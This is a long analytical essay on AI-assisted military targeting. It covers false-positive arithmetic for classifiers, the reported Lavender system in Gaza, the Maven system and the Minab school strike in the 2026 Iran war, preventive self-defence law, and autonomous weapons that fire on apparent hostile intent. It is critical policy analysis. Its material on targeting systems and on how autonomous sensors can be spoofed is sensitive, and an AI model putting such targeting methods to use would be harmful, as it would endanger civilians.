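An army can justify attacking a person who is doing nothing hostile at the moment only by claiming that the person belongs to an armed group. Software that sorts whole populations is therefore most useful to armies for supporting that claim.

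### Finding 5,000 fighters among a million people

Suppose a city has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 5,000 are fighters. An army has a classifier that flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It is right about 99% of the city's adults, which sounds excellent. When the army runs it on the whole city, it flags:

- 0.95 × 5,000 = 4,750 fighters
- 0.01 × 995,000 = 9,950 other people

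Of the 14,700 people on the resulting list, 32% are fighters. Most are not, because the 1% error rate, though low, applies to non-fighters, who outnumber fighters 199 to 1.

More generally, if *p* is the proportion of fighters in the population, *s* the share of them that the classifier catches and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags, then the proportion of the list that is correct is

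*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Now suppose the army wants to find the 50 people who will attack within the hour. A classifier with the same error rates would catch 47 or 48 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so under 0.5% of the people flagged would be about to attack. The real share would probably be lower, because it must be very hard to distinguish someone who will attack within the hour from someone who will attack next month, or who has thought about attacking and stayed at home.

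These numbers are invented, and different assumptions change the result a great deal:

| Assumption changed | People flagged | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,700 | 32% |
| The classifier catches 99% of fighters | 14,900 | 33% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of others | about 5,700 | 83% |
| It wrongly flags 5% of others | about 54,500 | 9% |
| The city has 30,000 fighters | 38,200 | 75% |
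| A second check, equally accurate, makes independent mistakes | about 4,600 | 98% |
| The second check repeats half of the false alarms | about 9,500 | 48% |

Catching more of the fighters hardly changes how many people are wrongly on the list. That number depends far more on how often the classifier flags someone who isn't a fighter, and on how common fighters are in the population. If analysts run the classifier only on men seen near a rocket launcher, instead of on the whole city, the proportion of fighters may be high enough for the classifier to work quite well.

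A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. For example, a witness's account of seeing a man fire a mortar doesn't depend on his phone records. A second program that uses the same records will probably be wrong about many of the same people, much as two safety barriers on a gun can fail together when they share a power supply. Both programs are likely to wrongly flag people who live with fighters, work beside them or have inherited their phones.

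Even if the search for the 50 attackers added a second check with the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first check's, only about 31% of the people left on the list would be about to attack.

### Signature strikes

Armies attacked people on the basis of patterns long before they had today's software. The United States began signature strikes on unidentified men in Pakistan in about 2008 and later carried them out in Yemen.

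The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller examined the reported signatures in 2013 and found that their legality varied. Someone handling explosives could be a lawful target. Being a man of military age in an area where militants were active was not enough, and neither was spending time with known militants. Other patterns would have been lawful grounds only with further evidence, which Heller thought the United States was unlikely to have before it attacked.

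Article 36 draws on his work to argue that the legal categories are too fluid to reduce to things a sensor can detect. It says that even a firearm would not establish which category a person belongs to, regardless of the person's clothing or location. This is plausible in north-west Pakistan, where many civilian men own rifles.

### Lavender and the Israeli army's denial

The most detailed allegations about predictive targeting by software concern Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation that relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises it. The officers said that in the early weeks of the war in Gaza, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad militants, and that an internal check found roughly one identification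 in ten to be wrong. Two of them alleged that early rules allowed attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior militant. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name. According to a passage quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), this was normally just to make sure that the target was male.

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explain how they think Lavender works. Israel has data on almost everyone in Gaza, including phone locations, payments, video footage and family ties. Lavender combines these and gives each person a score from 1 to 100 for the probability that he belongs to a militant group or is close to one. The army can then set a threshold and treat everyone above it as a target, so it could produce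 more targets by lowering the threshold, without new evidence against anyone.

Rehak says the method is positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier when only some of the people in the data have a label. Developers label the known members of the group and leave everyone else unlabelled, including civilians and undiscovered members. The software then looks for unlabelled people who resemble the known members. This suits intelligence work, since an army has a list of known fighters but no list of people confirmed to be innocent. But without a reliable sample of innocent people, developers cannot directly measure how often the software wrongly flags them. They have to estimate this false-alarm rate, which was one of the most important numbers in the city example, by assuming, for instance, that the known fighters are typical of the unknown ones.

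The IDF denies much of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people the army has confirmed it may attack. According to the IDF, analysts must verify each target independently, and commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

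Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. There probably was a tool that scored people, since an Israeli intelligence officer described one in a public talk in 2023, and an army could call such a tool a database. It is less certain how far officers relied on the scores. The six people who gave damaging accounts were describing work they had done themselves, but they are a small part of the army. The IDF's description of its rules does not show that busy officers followed them. The British defence think tank RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

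The reported error rate of one in ten means that 10% of the people on the list, or about 3,700 out of 37,000, should not have been there. In the city example, 68% of the list was wrong. The lower rate could be right, because Hamas had many more fighters than the example assumed. Israel estimated about 30,000 before the war, in a territory with roughly a million adults. With that many fighters, even the example's classifier would produce a list that was 75% correct. But no independent auditor has confirmed the reported rate, and it depends on what the checkers counted as a member.

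It is also unclear what the score is supposed to measure. Woodcock says it measures membership or closeness, while *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes a ranking of people by their inferred likelihood of posing a threat. Membership in a fighting role can make someone a lawful target, but closeness to a group or a general likelihood of being a threat cannot, so a score could accurately measure something that does not justify an attack.

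Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The organization's researchers could not establish exactly what data Lavender used, but they found military publications describing ways to link people to armed groups through shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone and address. Such clues may have been useful in peacetime, but once the war had driven most of Gaza's population from their homes, hundreds of thousands of innocent people were changing address and borrowing phones. If this movement and phone sharing had raised the false-alarm rate in the city example from 1% to 5%, only 9% of the people flagged would have been fighters.

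### The war with Iran

Much less is public about how AI helped choose individual people in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Most of what has come out concerns places. American forces used the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, found the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested how to do it. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was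 betrayed by AI* (2026), the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

One of the first day's strikes destroyed an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to 168, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, drawing on a Bloomberg report about the Pentagon's inquiry, says an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Officials also blamed rushed procedures and heavy reliance on AI.

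Former officers and others who spoke to Albergotti for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) blamed the people who had compiled and reviewed the target list. They thought software that compared old and new satellite images, or even an ordinary internet search, might have revealed the school. In July, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) noted that the Pentagon had made no official statement, and in late November O'Connor reported that it had still not released its findings.

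On this evidence, the error at Minab was an old label on a building that nobody corrected, rather than a software prediction that somebody was dangerous. Lists of people can go out of date in the same way, and those errors are harder to spot because a satellite image that shows a playground can't show that a man left an armed group in 2019.

Israel's attacks on Iranian leaders involved predictions about people. Shalev and Diamond (2026), in *Hacked traffic cameras and US intelligence*, report that Israel had hacked Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and used them to learn how people moved around the city. An Israeli source described a "target production machine" that took in this and other intelligence and produced a precise map coordinate, while a team of people validated its recommendations. Israel used this system in the attack that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

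The Israelis already knew who Khamenei was, so they were predicting where he would be. A prediction about someone's location does not affect whether they are a lawful target, but if it is wrong, the missile may kill whoever is there instead. NDTV's *Israel Is Using 'New, Classified' AI To Target Iran's Top Leaders*, relaying the Washington Post, describes a strike in early March on a building in Qom where Israel expected the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, to meet. The clerics had moved the meeting online. It is doubtful that they would have been lawful targets even if they had turned up, since choosing a leader is not fighting.

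### Earlier warning and fewer mistakes

The best reason to want predictions is that they give security forces more time to act. A man with a bomb under his coat may look like everyone else until he is close enough to use it, and the soldier at the checkpoint then has a second or two to react. If analysts had detected his plan from his messages and movements the day before, police might have arrested him at home. An Israeli researcher quoted by NDTV says AI has let Israel use data that was always available but that nobody could previously process.

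This is a strong argument for collecting warnings but a much weaker one for killing people because of them. A list on which under 0.5% of the names are correct might still help an army decide where to put extra guards. A mistake would then lead to an inconvenient search, provided the guards treat the list as a reason to look and not as proof. Even a search list has a drawback, because the software needs data about everyone. Human Rights Watch argues that the mass surveillance behind such systems violates the right to privacy.

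Supporters also expect software to make fewer mistakes than people. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) summarises the claim that faster processing and better pattern recognition could reduce human error and harm to civilians. Unaided American analysts made a fatal error on 29 August 2021, when they followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours and became convinced that its driver was preparing to bomb the airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and had been loading containers of water. The drone strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. A program that linked the car to his employer might have prevented the strike.

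Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times reported. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are old, and the software has probably improved since. They also cover only recognising things in images, which is easier to score than deciding whether a stranger belongs to an armed group. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for predictions about people.

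Better accuracy could still lead to more wrongful deaths if it encouraged an army to attack more often. An army that is wrong in 10% of 100 strikes makes 10 mistakes, while one that is wrong in 5% of 1,000 strikes makes 50. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that this happened in Gaza, where the army said it had struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. He mainly blames the government's intentions, but also blames the software for making them achievable. RUSI's analysis is more restrained, but it also finds stronger evidence of greater speed than of greater accuracy.

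### Checking predictions about the dead

To find out whether software makes fewer mistakes than analysts, someone has to check whether it flagged the right people, which is difficult if those people are dead.

Investigators can sometimes check afterwards whether the dead belonged to an armed group. They can talk to families and neighbours, and armed groups publish the names of fighters they have lost, though a group may hide some losses or claim men who never fought for it. Armies often make little effort to check. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration counted all men of military age killed in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence explicitly proved them innocent after their deaths. Under such a rule, a strike that killed ten unknown men would be recorded as ten correct identifications. The Pentagon defended the strike on Ahmadi in Kabul until journalists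 traced him through his family and his employer, but a farmer killed in a remote valley might never have been cleared.

The same problem may exist in Gaza. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, summarizes an essay by Ben Daniel, a fierce critic of the war. According to the summary, Daniel claims that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after the software flagged them, and that by August 2026 it had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of attacks. If he is right about the records, the army could not use them to find its mistakes. If developers then trained the software on those records, it would learn to flag more people who resembled those wrongly killed.

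A forecast is even harder to check, because killing people removes the evidence of whether they would have attacked. Suppose an army kills all of the roughly 10,000 people whom the classifier flagged as about to attack within the hour. None of them attacks, so the forecast appears to have been perfect, even though more than 99% of them would not have attacked if they had lived.

A better test would be for an army to run the software for several months without acting on its output, then count how many of the people it had flagged went on to attack and how many attackers it had missed. For comparison, analysts without the software could make their own predictions about the same population. This would test predictions of attacks fairly well, but it would be a weaker test of whether the software can identify members of an armed group, since a fighter may stay at home during the trial. No army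 appears to have published such a trial of software that selects people. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they test and evaluate it.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing harm to civilians, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks a decision afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine makes it. He also said that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. He is right that an army which never checks cannot know whether its tools help. But checking afterwards cannot help the people already killed, so an army should know how often its predictions are wrong before it uses them to decide whom to kill.

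### Why predictive targeting needs its own rule

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not stop this, because it would not cover decision support systems. As Woodcock says, Lavender is not an attack system, and its results go into schedules for aircraft, artillery and ground troops. If an officer approves a name from the list and a pilot drops the bomb, one person has approved the attack and another has carried it out. A hardware interlock would not prevent the attack either, because the operator would have acted.

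The treaty that Human Rights Watch wants might go a little further, because its general duty to keep meaningful human control applies to the use of force rather than to a type of weapon. An officer who approved names without looking at them might breach that duty. But an officer who studied a forecast for an hour, understood it fully and then ordered a man killed for something the man had not yet done would have exercised plenty of control, even though his reason for attacking was wrong.

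Nobody seems to have proposed a worded ban on predictive targeting. The nearest thing is a request from Article 36 before the review conference of November 2026. It urged states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons and also to give specific attention to AI-led targeting systems and the rules for them. A separate rule might read roughly like this:

1. No one may attack a person on the ground that he is likely to take part in hostilities in the future.
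2. No one may treat a person as a member of an armed group solely because of a score, or because of his associations, movements or pattern of communications. A human must first examine evidence of what that person himself does for the group.
3. Armed forces may use predictions to decide whom to watch, to find a person who is already a lawful target, or to call off an attack.
4. After each attack on a person, the state must keep the evidence and investigate whether it was correct.

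Clause 1 mostly restates existing law, though it would stop a government from passing off a forecast as a finding about membership. It would not protect the man carrying a bomb towards the road, because he is already taking part in an attack. None of the clauses depends on AI, so they would apply equally to signature strikes and to the analysts who followed the Toyota.

Clause 2 would change the most, and armies would resist it. Fighters who hide among civilians may leave little trace except their phones and contacts, and an army that had to wait for better evidence would let some of them go. There is also no sharp line between observing and inferring, since a soldier who sees a man carry a rocket to a launcher still infers that he means to fire it. The clause would have to treat an intercepted call in which a man orders an attack as evidence of what he does, but treat his frequent calls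 to a commander as mere association.

The word "solely" is also a weakness. An officer could add one vague report from an informer to a high score and say that he had not relied on the score alone. Leaving the word out would prevent that, but it might also bar an army from counting a fighter's daily visits to a weapons store as evidence against him.

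## Preventive self-defence as a justification for acting first

Governments sometimes attack a country because they expect it to attack them, and they usually call this self-defence. Whether it is lawful depends largely on how near the expected attack is and how good the evidence for it is. Some lawyers now argue that AI will let states predict such attacks years ahead. A similar problem arises on a smaller scale when the rules for ships, patrols and sentry guns allow them to fire first at someone who seems about to attack.

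### Three readings of Article 51

The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves each state's "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". Customary law adds that force must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would stop the attack, and proportionate.

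On the strictest reading of Article 51, a state may use force only after an attack has begun. A missile in flight already counts as an attack, so the state may shoot it down before it hits. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein extends this to any attacker who has set out on an apparently irreversible course. Lubell (2014), in *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World*, objects that troops marching towards a border can turn back, so a state that strikes them is still anticipating an attack.

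A second reading also allows anticipatory self-defence, which is force against an imminent attack. Its supporters argue that the Charter calls the right "inherent" because states had it before the Charter, and that it is unreasonable to make a government wait for a devastating attack. In 2014 Lubell found growing support for this reading but no clear majority, and the International Court of Justice has avoided ruling on it.

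The widest reading of the right to self-defence also includes preventive self-defence, which is force against a threat that is not yet imminent. Few lawyers accept it. Writers and governments use "pre-emptive" for both anticipatory and preventive force, so readers cannot tell from the word alone which right a government is claiming.

| Situation | Only after an attack begins | Also against an imminent attack | Also against a more distant threat |
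|---|---|---|---|
| A missile is in flight | Force allowed | Force allowed | Force allowed |
| An army at the border has orders to cross at dawn | Not yet | Force allowed | Force allowed |
| A hostile government is building a reactor that could one day supply a bomb | No | No | Force allowed if the threat is grave enough |

### From the *Caroline* to the last window of opportunity

In December 1837 British forces boarded the *Caroline*, an American steamboat said to be supplying rebels in Canada, set it on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He meant this as a complaint, but lawyers now usually use his wording to test whether an attack is imminent.

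Lubell finds that later practice requires the expected attack to be imminent and specific, rather than a general danger. The judges at Nuremberg rejected Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing, because no landing was imminent. Many governments seem to have tolerated Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed near the border. They condemned Israel in 1981 for bombing Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Israel had argued that it could not wait because bombing a working reactor would harm the people around it, but nobody could point to an attack that Iraq was about to launch.

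After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government tried to loosen the test. Its 2002 National Security Strategy observed that lawyers had looked for a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces, but that terrorists and "rogue states" would give no such warning. The United States would therefore act first against a sufficient threat, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

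There is a serious case for preventive self-defence. If an enemy can hide its preparations and deliver a nuclear weapon within minutes, a government that waits until an attack is imminent may be too late to stop it. Striking early may also kill far fewer people than a war against a country that already has the bomb. The UN Charter makes the Security Council responsible for dealing with such dangers, but any of the five permanent members can veto action. If a state obeys the strict rule, an enemy that ignores the rule could therefore destroy its cities.

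Some lawyers, including the American Michael Schmitt, try to fit this case into existing law by redefining imminence. They consider a threat imminent if a state has reached its last window of opportunity to stop it, even if the attack itself is some way off. They can cite the International Court of Justice, which said in a 1997 case about dams on the Danube that a distant danger may be "imminent" if it is certain and inevitable. Lubell replies that the Danube case concerned environmental science, not guesses about what a foreign government intends. He also asks what the state would be losing its last chance to do. It might be to stop the enemy from acquiring a weapon, to stop it from using one, or just to destroy the factory with bombers.

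A panel of experts appointed by the UN secretary-general took the middle position in 2004. It accepted force against an imminent attack if the force was proportionate and nothing else would stop the attack. For more distant threats, it told states to take their evidence to the Security Council, and warned that "allowing one to so act is to allow all". Britain's attorney general had told Parliament much the same earlier that year, although Britain had joined the invasion of Iraq.

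Lubell concedes that no future attack is ever certain, so governments have to decide how sure is sure enough. He suggests that a government which would normally want to be 95% certain of a specific attack might act at 80% if the attack would be nuclear. A simple model shows where such balancing leads. Let *p* be the chance that the attack will come, *H* the harm it would do and *W* the harm of a needless war. If a strike is sure to prevent the attack, striking does less harm on average when

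*pH* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or *p* > *W* / (*W* + *H*).

Setting the threshold for acting first at a 95% chance of attack means treating a needless war as 19 times as bad as the attack, and an 80% threshold means treating it as four times as bad. But if a nuclear attack would be 99 times as bad as a needless war, the threshold falls to 1%. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney took roughly this position, saying that even a 1% chance of terrorists getting help to build a nuclear weapon called for the same response as a certainty.

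Iran can apply the same formula. If it knows that Israel might strike on slight evidence, it has more reason to strike first, which gives Israel better evidence of a threat. Lubell avoids the worst of this by requiring a specific attack in the near future, however destructive the weapon. That seems to be the most a defender of the imminence test can concede without abandoning it.

### Whether AI could see far enough ahead

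If preventive self-defence is objectionable because nobody can predict wars, a good enough predictor might remove the objection. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard argued that AI could lawfully authorise force against a grave threat that is not yet imminent. They start from a Pentagon briefing in July 2021, in which an American general described using AI to predict events days ahead. They then imagine far more capable systems that governments have put inside robots and trusted to choose a course of action unsupervised.

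Grimal and Pollard think current law makes states wait too long. By the time a state has suffered an attack, its response may look more like a reprisal, which is generally illegal, than a defence. But a state that acts years earlier can hardly claim that force is its last resort, as the necessity test requires. Grimal and Pollard would therefore apply the test to the moment of the expected attack. Suppose that in 2021 an AI predicts an attack in 2029. If it has worked through every course of events and found that only force will remain in 2029, they would treat force as already the last resort in 2021. The AI would also have to consider the aftermath of the war, and act early only if doing so would cause less harm. Its targets would have to be lawful under the rules for fighting wars.

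Their model is a chess engine, which chooses opening moves with a view to the endgame and makes moves that people cannot understand. But chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, and even so, no engine can calculate every possible game. Foreign governments hide a great deal, and they change. If a forecast for 2029 depended on eight developments, one in each of eight years, and the AI correctly gave each a 90% chance, the chance of all eight happening would be 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

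Even a much better forecaster would have trouble meeting the necessity test. An AI that could predict events eight years ahead would also be unusually good at finding a treaty, bribe, sanction or change of government that would prevent the war. It would have to show that none of these could work, which is harder than predicting that an attack will come if nobody acts. A strike in 2021 would also remove the evidence of whether the forecast was right, just as killing a suspect removes the evidence of whether he would have attacked.

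Much of Grimal and Pollard's argument concerns propaganda. They believe that states already defend themselves constantly by trying to influence and destabilise their rivals, and that this is pre-emptive self-defence, in the sense of acting against threats that are not imminent. Since most propaganda does not count as force, its acceptance is weak evidence that a state may start a war over a threat it only predicts. Grimal and Pollard call their conclusion highly provocative.

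Other international lawyers think that even fully autonomous AI would leave the law on starting force essentially unchanged. Under that law, the legality of a response depends on whether an attack was under way or imminent and how grave it was, not on whether a president, a committee or a program decided to respond. A mistaken belief does not turn a harmless act into an armed attack. AI might produce better evidence that an attack is imminent, much as satellites did, and lawyers will have to consider what imminence means as weapons become faster. But better evidence about a distant threat does not make the threat imminent. This view is more convincing because it lets states benefit from accurate warnings without creating a special exemption for those with the most advanced AI.

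### The strikes on Iran

Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 and the American and Israeli attack of February 2026 tested these arguments. Political leaders, not the targeting software described earlier, decided to start both wars.

In June 2025 Israel opened its campaign against Iran with about 200 aircraft, which struck nuclear sites, missile facilities, military commanders and nuclear scientists. Israel's army called the attack "preemptive" and said that Iran was closer than ever to a nuclear weapon. This and Iran's repeated threats to destroy Israel supposedly made the danger imminent. Israel's ambassador to the UN also cited signs that Iran was planning a new attack on several fronts. Within hours the legal scholar Marko Milanovic concluded that the operation was almost certainly illegal, because nobody had shown that Iran had decided to attack soon.

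Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025) sets out the best defence of Israel's attack on Iran, arguing that the two countries were already at war. It treats preventive self-defence as unlawful and does not rely on it. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, and it supported armed groups that had been attacking Israel since October 2023. The paper argues that a country already defending itself does not need a new justification for each attack and may respond when the enemy is about to become much more dangerous, since surprise offensives have always been part of wars of self-defence.

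Milanovic answered that Israel's leaders had described their purpose as preventing a future nuclear attack, and that an occasional missile from an allied group could not make it necessary and proportionate to kill Iran's military leadership. The second point is stronger. Calling the conflict a single war removes the question of imminence, but the response must still be proportionate, which Just Security accepts is the harder question. *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence* (Kleczkowska, 2023) gives an example of how strict the International Court of Justice can be. In 2003 the court held that the United States had acted disproportionately in destroying two Iranian frigates and other vessels after a mine of uncertain origin damaged one American warship.

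The case for the second attack, on 28 February 2026, was weaker. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) reports a broad consensus among international lawyers that it was illegal. Schmitt had allowed that the 2025 strikes might have been lawful anticipatory self-defence, but shortly before the 2026 attack he and two colleagues wrote that no similar justification existed. The writers who had defended the 2025 operation as part of an ongoing war also had doubts. There had been ceasefires since then, and the first strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme, so the threat was less urgent.

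Israel seems to have argued that the earlier war had never ended and that it had a last window of opportunity because Iran was moving its programmes to sites that bombs could not reach. But reports in June 2025 had also described a short window. If that window could reopen within nine months, it was not the last one, and a state that destroys a rival's factories whenever they near completion could make the same claim indefinitely.

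The American government gave several explanations for attacking Iran. Its ambassador to the UN described 47 years of Iranian hostility as a series of armed attacks, while President Trump said that Iran was going to attack first. The White House's report to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio made the most unusual argument, which he later retracted. He said that the United States had expected Israel to attack Iran and Iran to retaliate against American forces, and that "we were not going to sit there and absorb a blow before we responded".

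Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) calls Rubio's argument "double preemption", where preemption means using force against an imminent attack. One objection is that the argument depends on two predictions, that Israel would attack Iran and that Iran would respond by hitting American bases. If each had been 80% likely, with the second figure assuming that Israel attacked, the chance of both would have been only 64%. A country uninvolved in the first attack might still have a claim to self-defence, at least in theory, because it would be an innocent victim of the retaliation. But the United States had planned the attack with Israel for months and supplied intelligence for it. It could have removed the danger to its bases by withdrawing from the plan and pressing Israel to stop, so force against Iran was not necessary, and Rubio's argument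 fails even if both predictions were correct.

Many governments judged the operation less harshly than the lawyers did. Canada and Australia supported it, and Germany's chancellor said it was not the time to lecture allies. Spain and Italy considered it illegal, and China and Russia condemned it. Just Security suggests two ideas that may explain the sympathetic reactions. One is that an attack can be illegal but legitimate, as many people considered NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo to be. The other is that no law can require a state to accept its own destruction. Both ideas have some moral force, particularly while the Security Council is deadlocked, but each lets the attacker judge its own case. They are reasons to break or change the rule on imminent attacks, but they don't show that the rule already allows preventive war.

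### A right to fight does not settle how

An attack has to satisfy two separate bodies of law, one on when a state may use force and one on how it may use it. Even if Israel had a right to use force in June 2025, that right would not by itself make everyone it killed a lawful target.

| | Law on starting force | Law on conducting it (IHL) |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | May this state use force at all? | May this person or object be attacked, with this weapon, in this way? |
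| Whom it binds | States | Both sides equally, including each soldier |
| What proportionality compares | The defensive force with the attack, or with what it takes to stop the attack | Expected civilian harm with the military advantage of a particular attack |
| What a breach means | The state has fought an unlawful war | A particular attack is unlawful, even in a lawful war |

The case of the nuclear scientists shows why the separation matters. Even if Israel's argument about Iran's bomb justified acting against Iran, it would not show that a civilian physicist asleep at home was taking a direct part in hostilities. The separation also protects the attacker's soldiers, who do not become war criminals just because their government started an illegal war.

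Kleczkowska points out that the law of self-defence excludes no type of weapon in advance. But she also quotes the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which says that proportionate self-defence must still comply with the law of armed conflict. An invaded country's right of self-defence therefore does not settle whether its sentry guns may fire at people without an operator. If states banned such guns, the ban would bind the invaded country as well as the invader. The invaded country might reply that it needs the guns to survive, but that is an argument about military need and deserves to be answered as one.

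### Firing first on signs of hostile intent

Armed forces give their units standing permission to defend themselves because a commander under threat, such as a ship's captain with a missile boat approaching at speed, has no time to get legal advice. The American rules of engagement, whose unclassified part dates from 2005, let a unit respond with force to a hostile act or to "hostile intent", defined as the threat of imminent force. Under these rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. The rules matter most in peacetime, in a crisis or when soldiers do not know whom they are facing, since known enemy fighters in a war are lawful targets anyway.

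There are good reasons to let people fire first. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the crew never fired at it. Fourteen months later the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter. A rule that only made crews quicker or slower to fire could not have prevented both errors.

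The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, published in 2009 by an Italian institute of humanitarian law, lists possible signs of hostile intent, including aiming weapons, closing to firing range, ignoring warnings and illuminating a target with radar. It also suggests ways to find out what the other side intends, such as calling by radio, changing course, firing warning shots and illuminating the other side with fire-control radar. One crew may therefore use its radar to find out what another intends, and the other crew may take this for the start of an attack. In December 2018 Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of pointing its fire-control radar at a Japanese patrol aircraft, which South Korea denied. The aircraft's crew flew away and asked the ship by radio what it was doing. Neither side fired, and the two governments argued about the incident for years.

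A machine can detect a radar beam or a raised rifle faster than a person can, but it has much more difficulty determining the intent behind them. Suppose a sentry gun on a quiet border detects a hunter with a rifle and turns to track him. He hears the motor and looks round, and the barrel of his rifle swings with him. The gun registers this as a man aiming a weapon at it, although its own movement caused his. A human guard might guess what had happened, or shout and see how the man responded.

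An enemy can also fake the signs of an attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), Leys imagined a militant group placing a targeting radar on the roof of a school. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radars and dives into them, might then attack the school, destroying its own record of what it had detected. False alarms also occur without deception. Leys recalls that in the 1950s an American warning system mistook a flock of geese for Soviet missiles. As with lists of suspects, most alarms will be false when real attacks are rare.

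People do not always judge better than machines. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and its officers had been out of contact with Moscow for two days. The temperature on board had reached 45°C, and some of the officers thought that war had begun. In Leys's account, the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, prevented the torpedo's launch because he did not believe that the Americans were attacking. A computer would not have suffered from the heat, but it might well have classified explosions around the hull as an attack. Arkhipov's refusal mattered because the procedure required his consent, and a less thoughtful officer might have given it.

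Leys and Kleczkowska disagree about whether an autonomous weapon should ever fire first. Kleczkowska sees little legal difficulty with weapons such as Israel's Iron Dome, because they intercept rockets already in flight. She would not let autonomous weapons strike in anticipation, since a programmer would have to decide beforehand what counts as a threat, which data prove it and when force has become the last resort. Leys would allow such a strike when a threat to human life meets the *Caroline* test. The test is hard to apply to a computer because it requires that the threat leave "no moment for deliberation". A program can compare thousands of options in a second, when a person would have no time to deliberate, so it is unclear whose deliberation should count.

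### When the machine is wrong

Criminal law in many countries excuses a soldier who fired because he honestly and reasonably believed he was about to die. International law is stricter with states. Leys argues that a state has no defence if it reasonably but mistakenly believed it was defending itself, because force cannot be necessary to stop an attack that does not exist. He expects autonomous weapons to make courts rely even more on what actually happened. Investigators can ask a soldier why he fired, but an AI may give no explanation that anyone can check.

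The state has to prove that it acted in self-defence, so Leys would require an autonomous weapon to send its data to another system before it fires. He calls this the "orange box" rule, after the colour of flight recorders. The rule would help after a strike like the one on the school, although a record of everything the drone detected might still not explain why it attacked.

A government may also find it convenient to blame the machine. If a border gun kills three foreign soldiers, blaming a software fault gives both governments a way to avoid war without losing face. They could then settle on compensation, as the law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed for serious harm by autonomous weapons. Leys sees the attraction but warns that a government might go further and deny that the shooting was its own act. That would undermine the rule that commanders answer for the weapons they use. Admitting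 responsibility and calling the shooting a mistake would be better, and can calm a crisis just as well.

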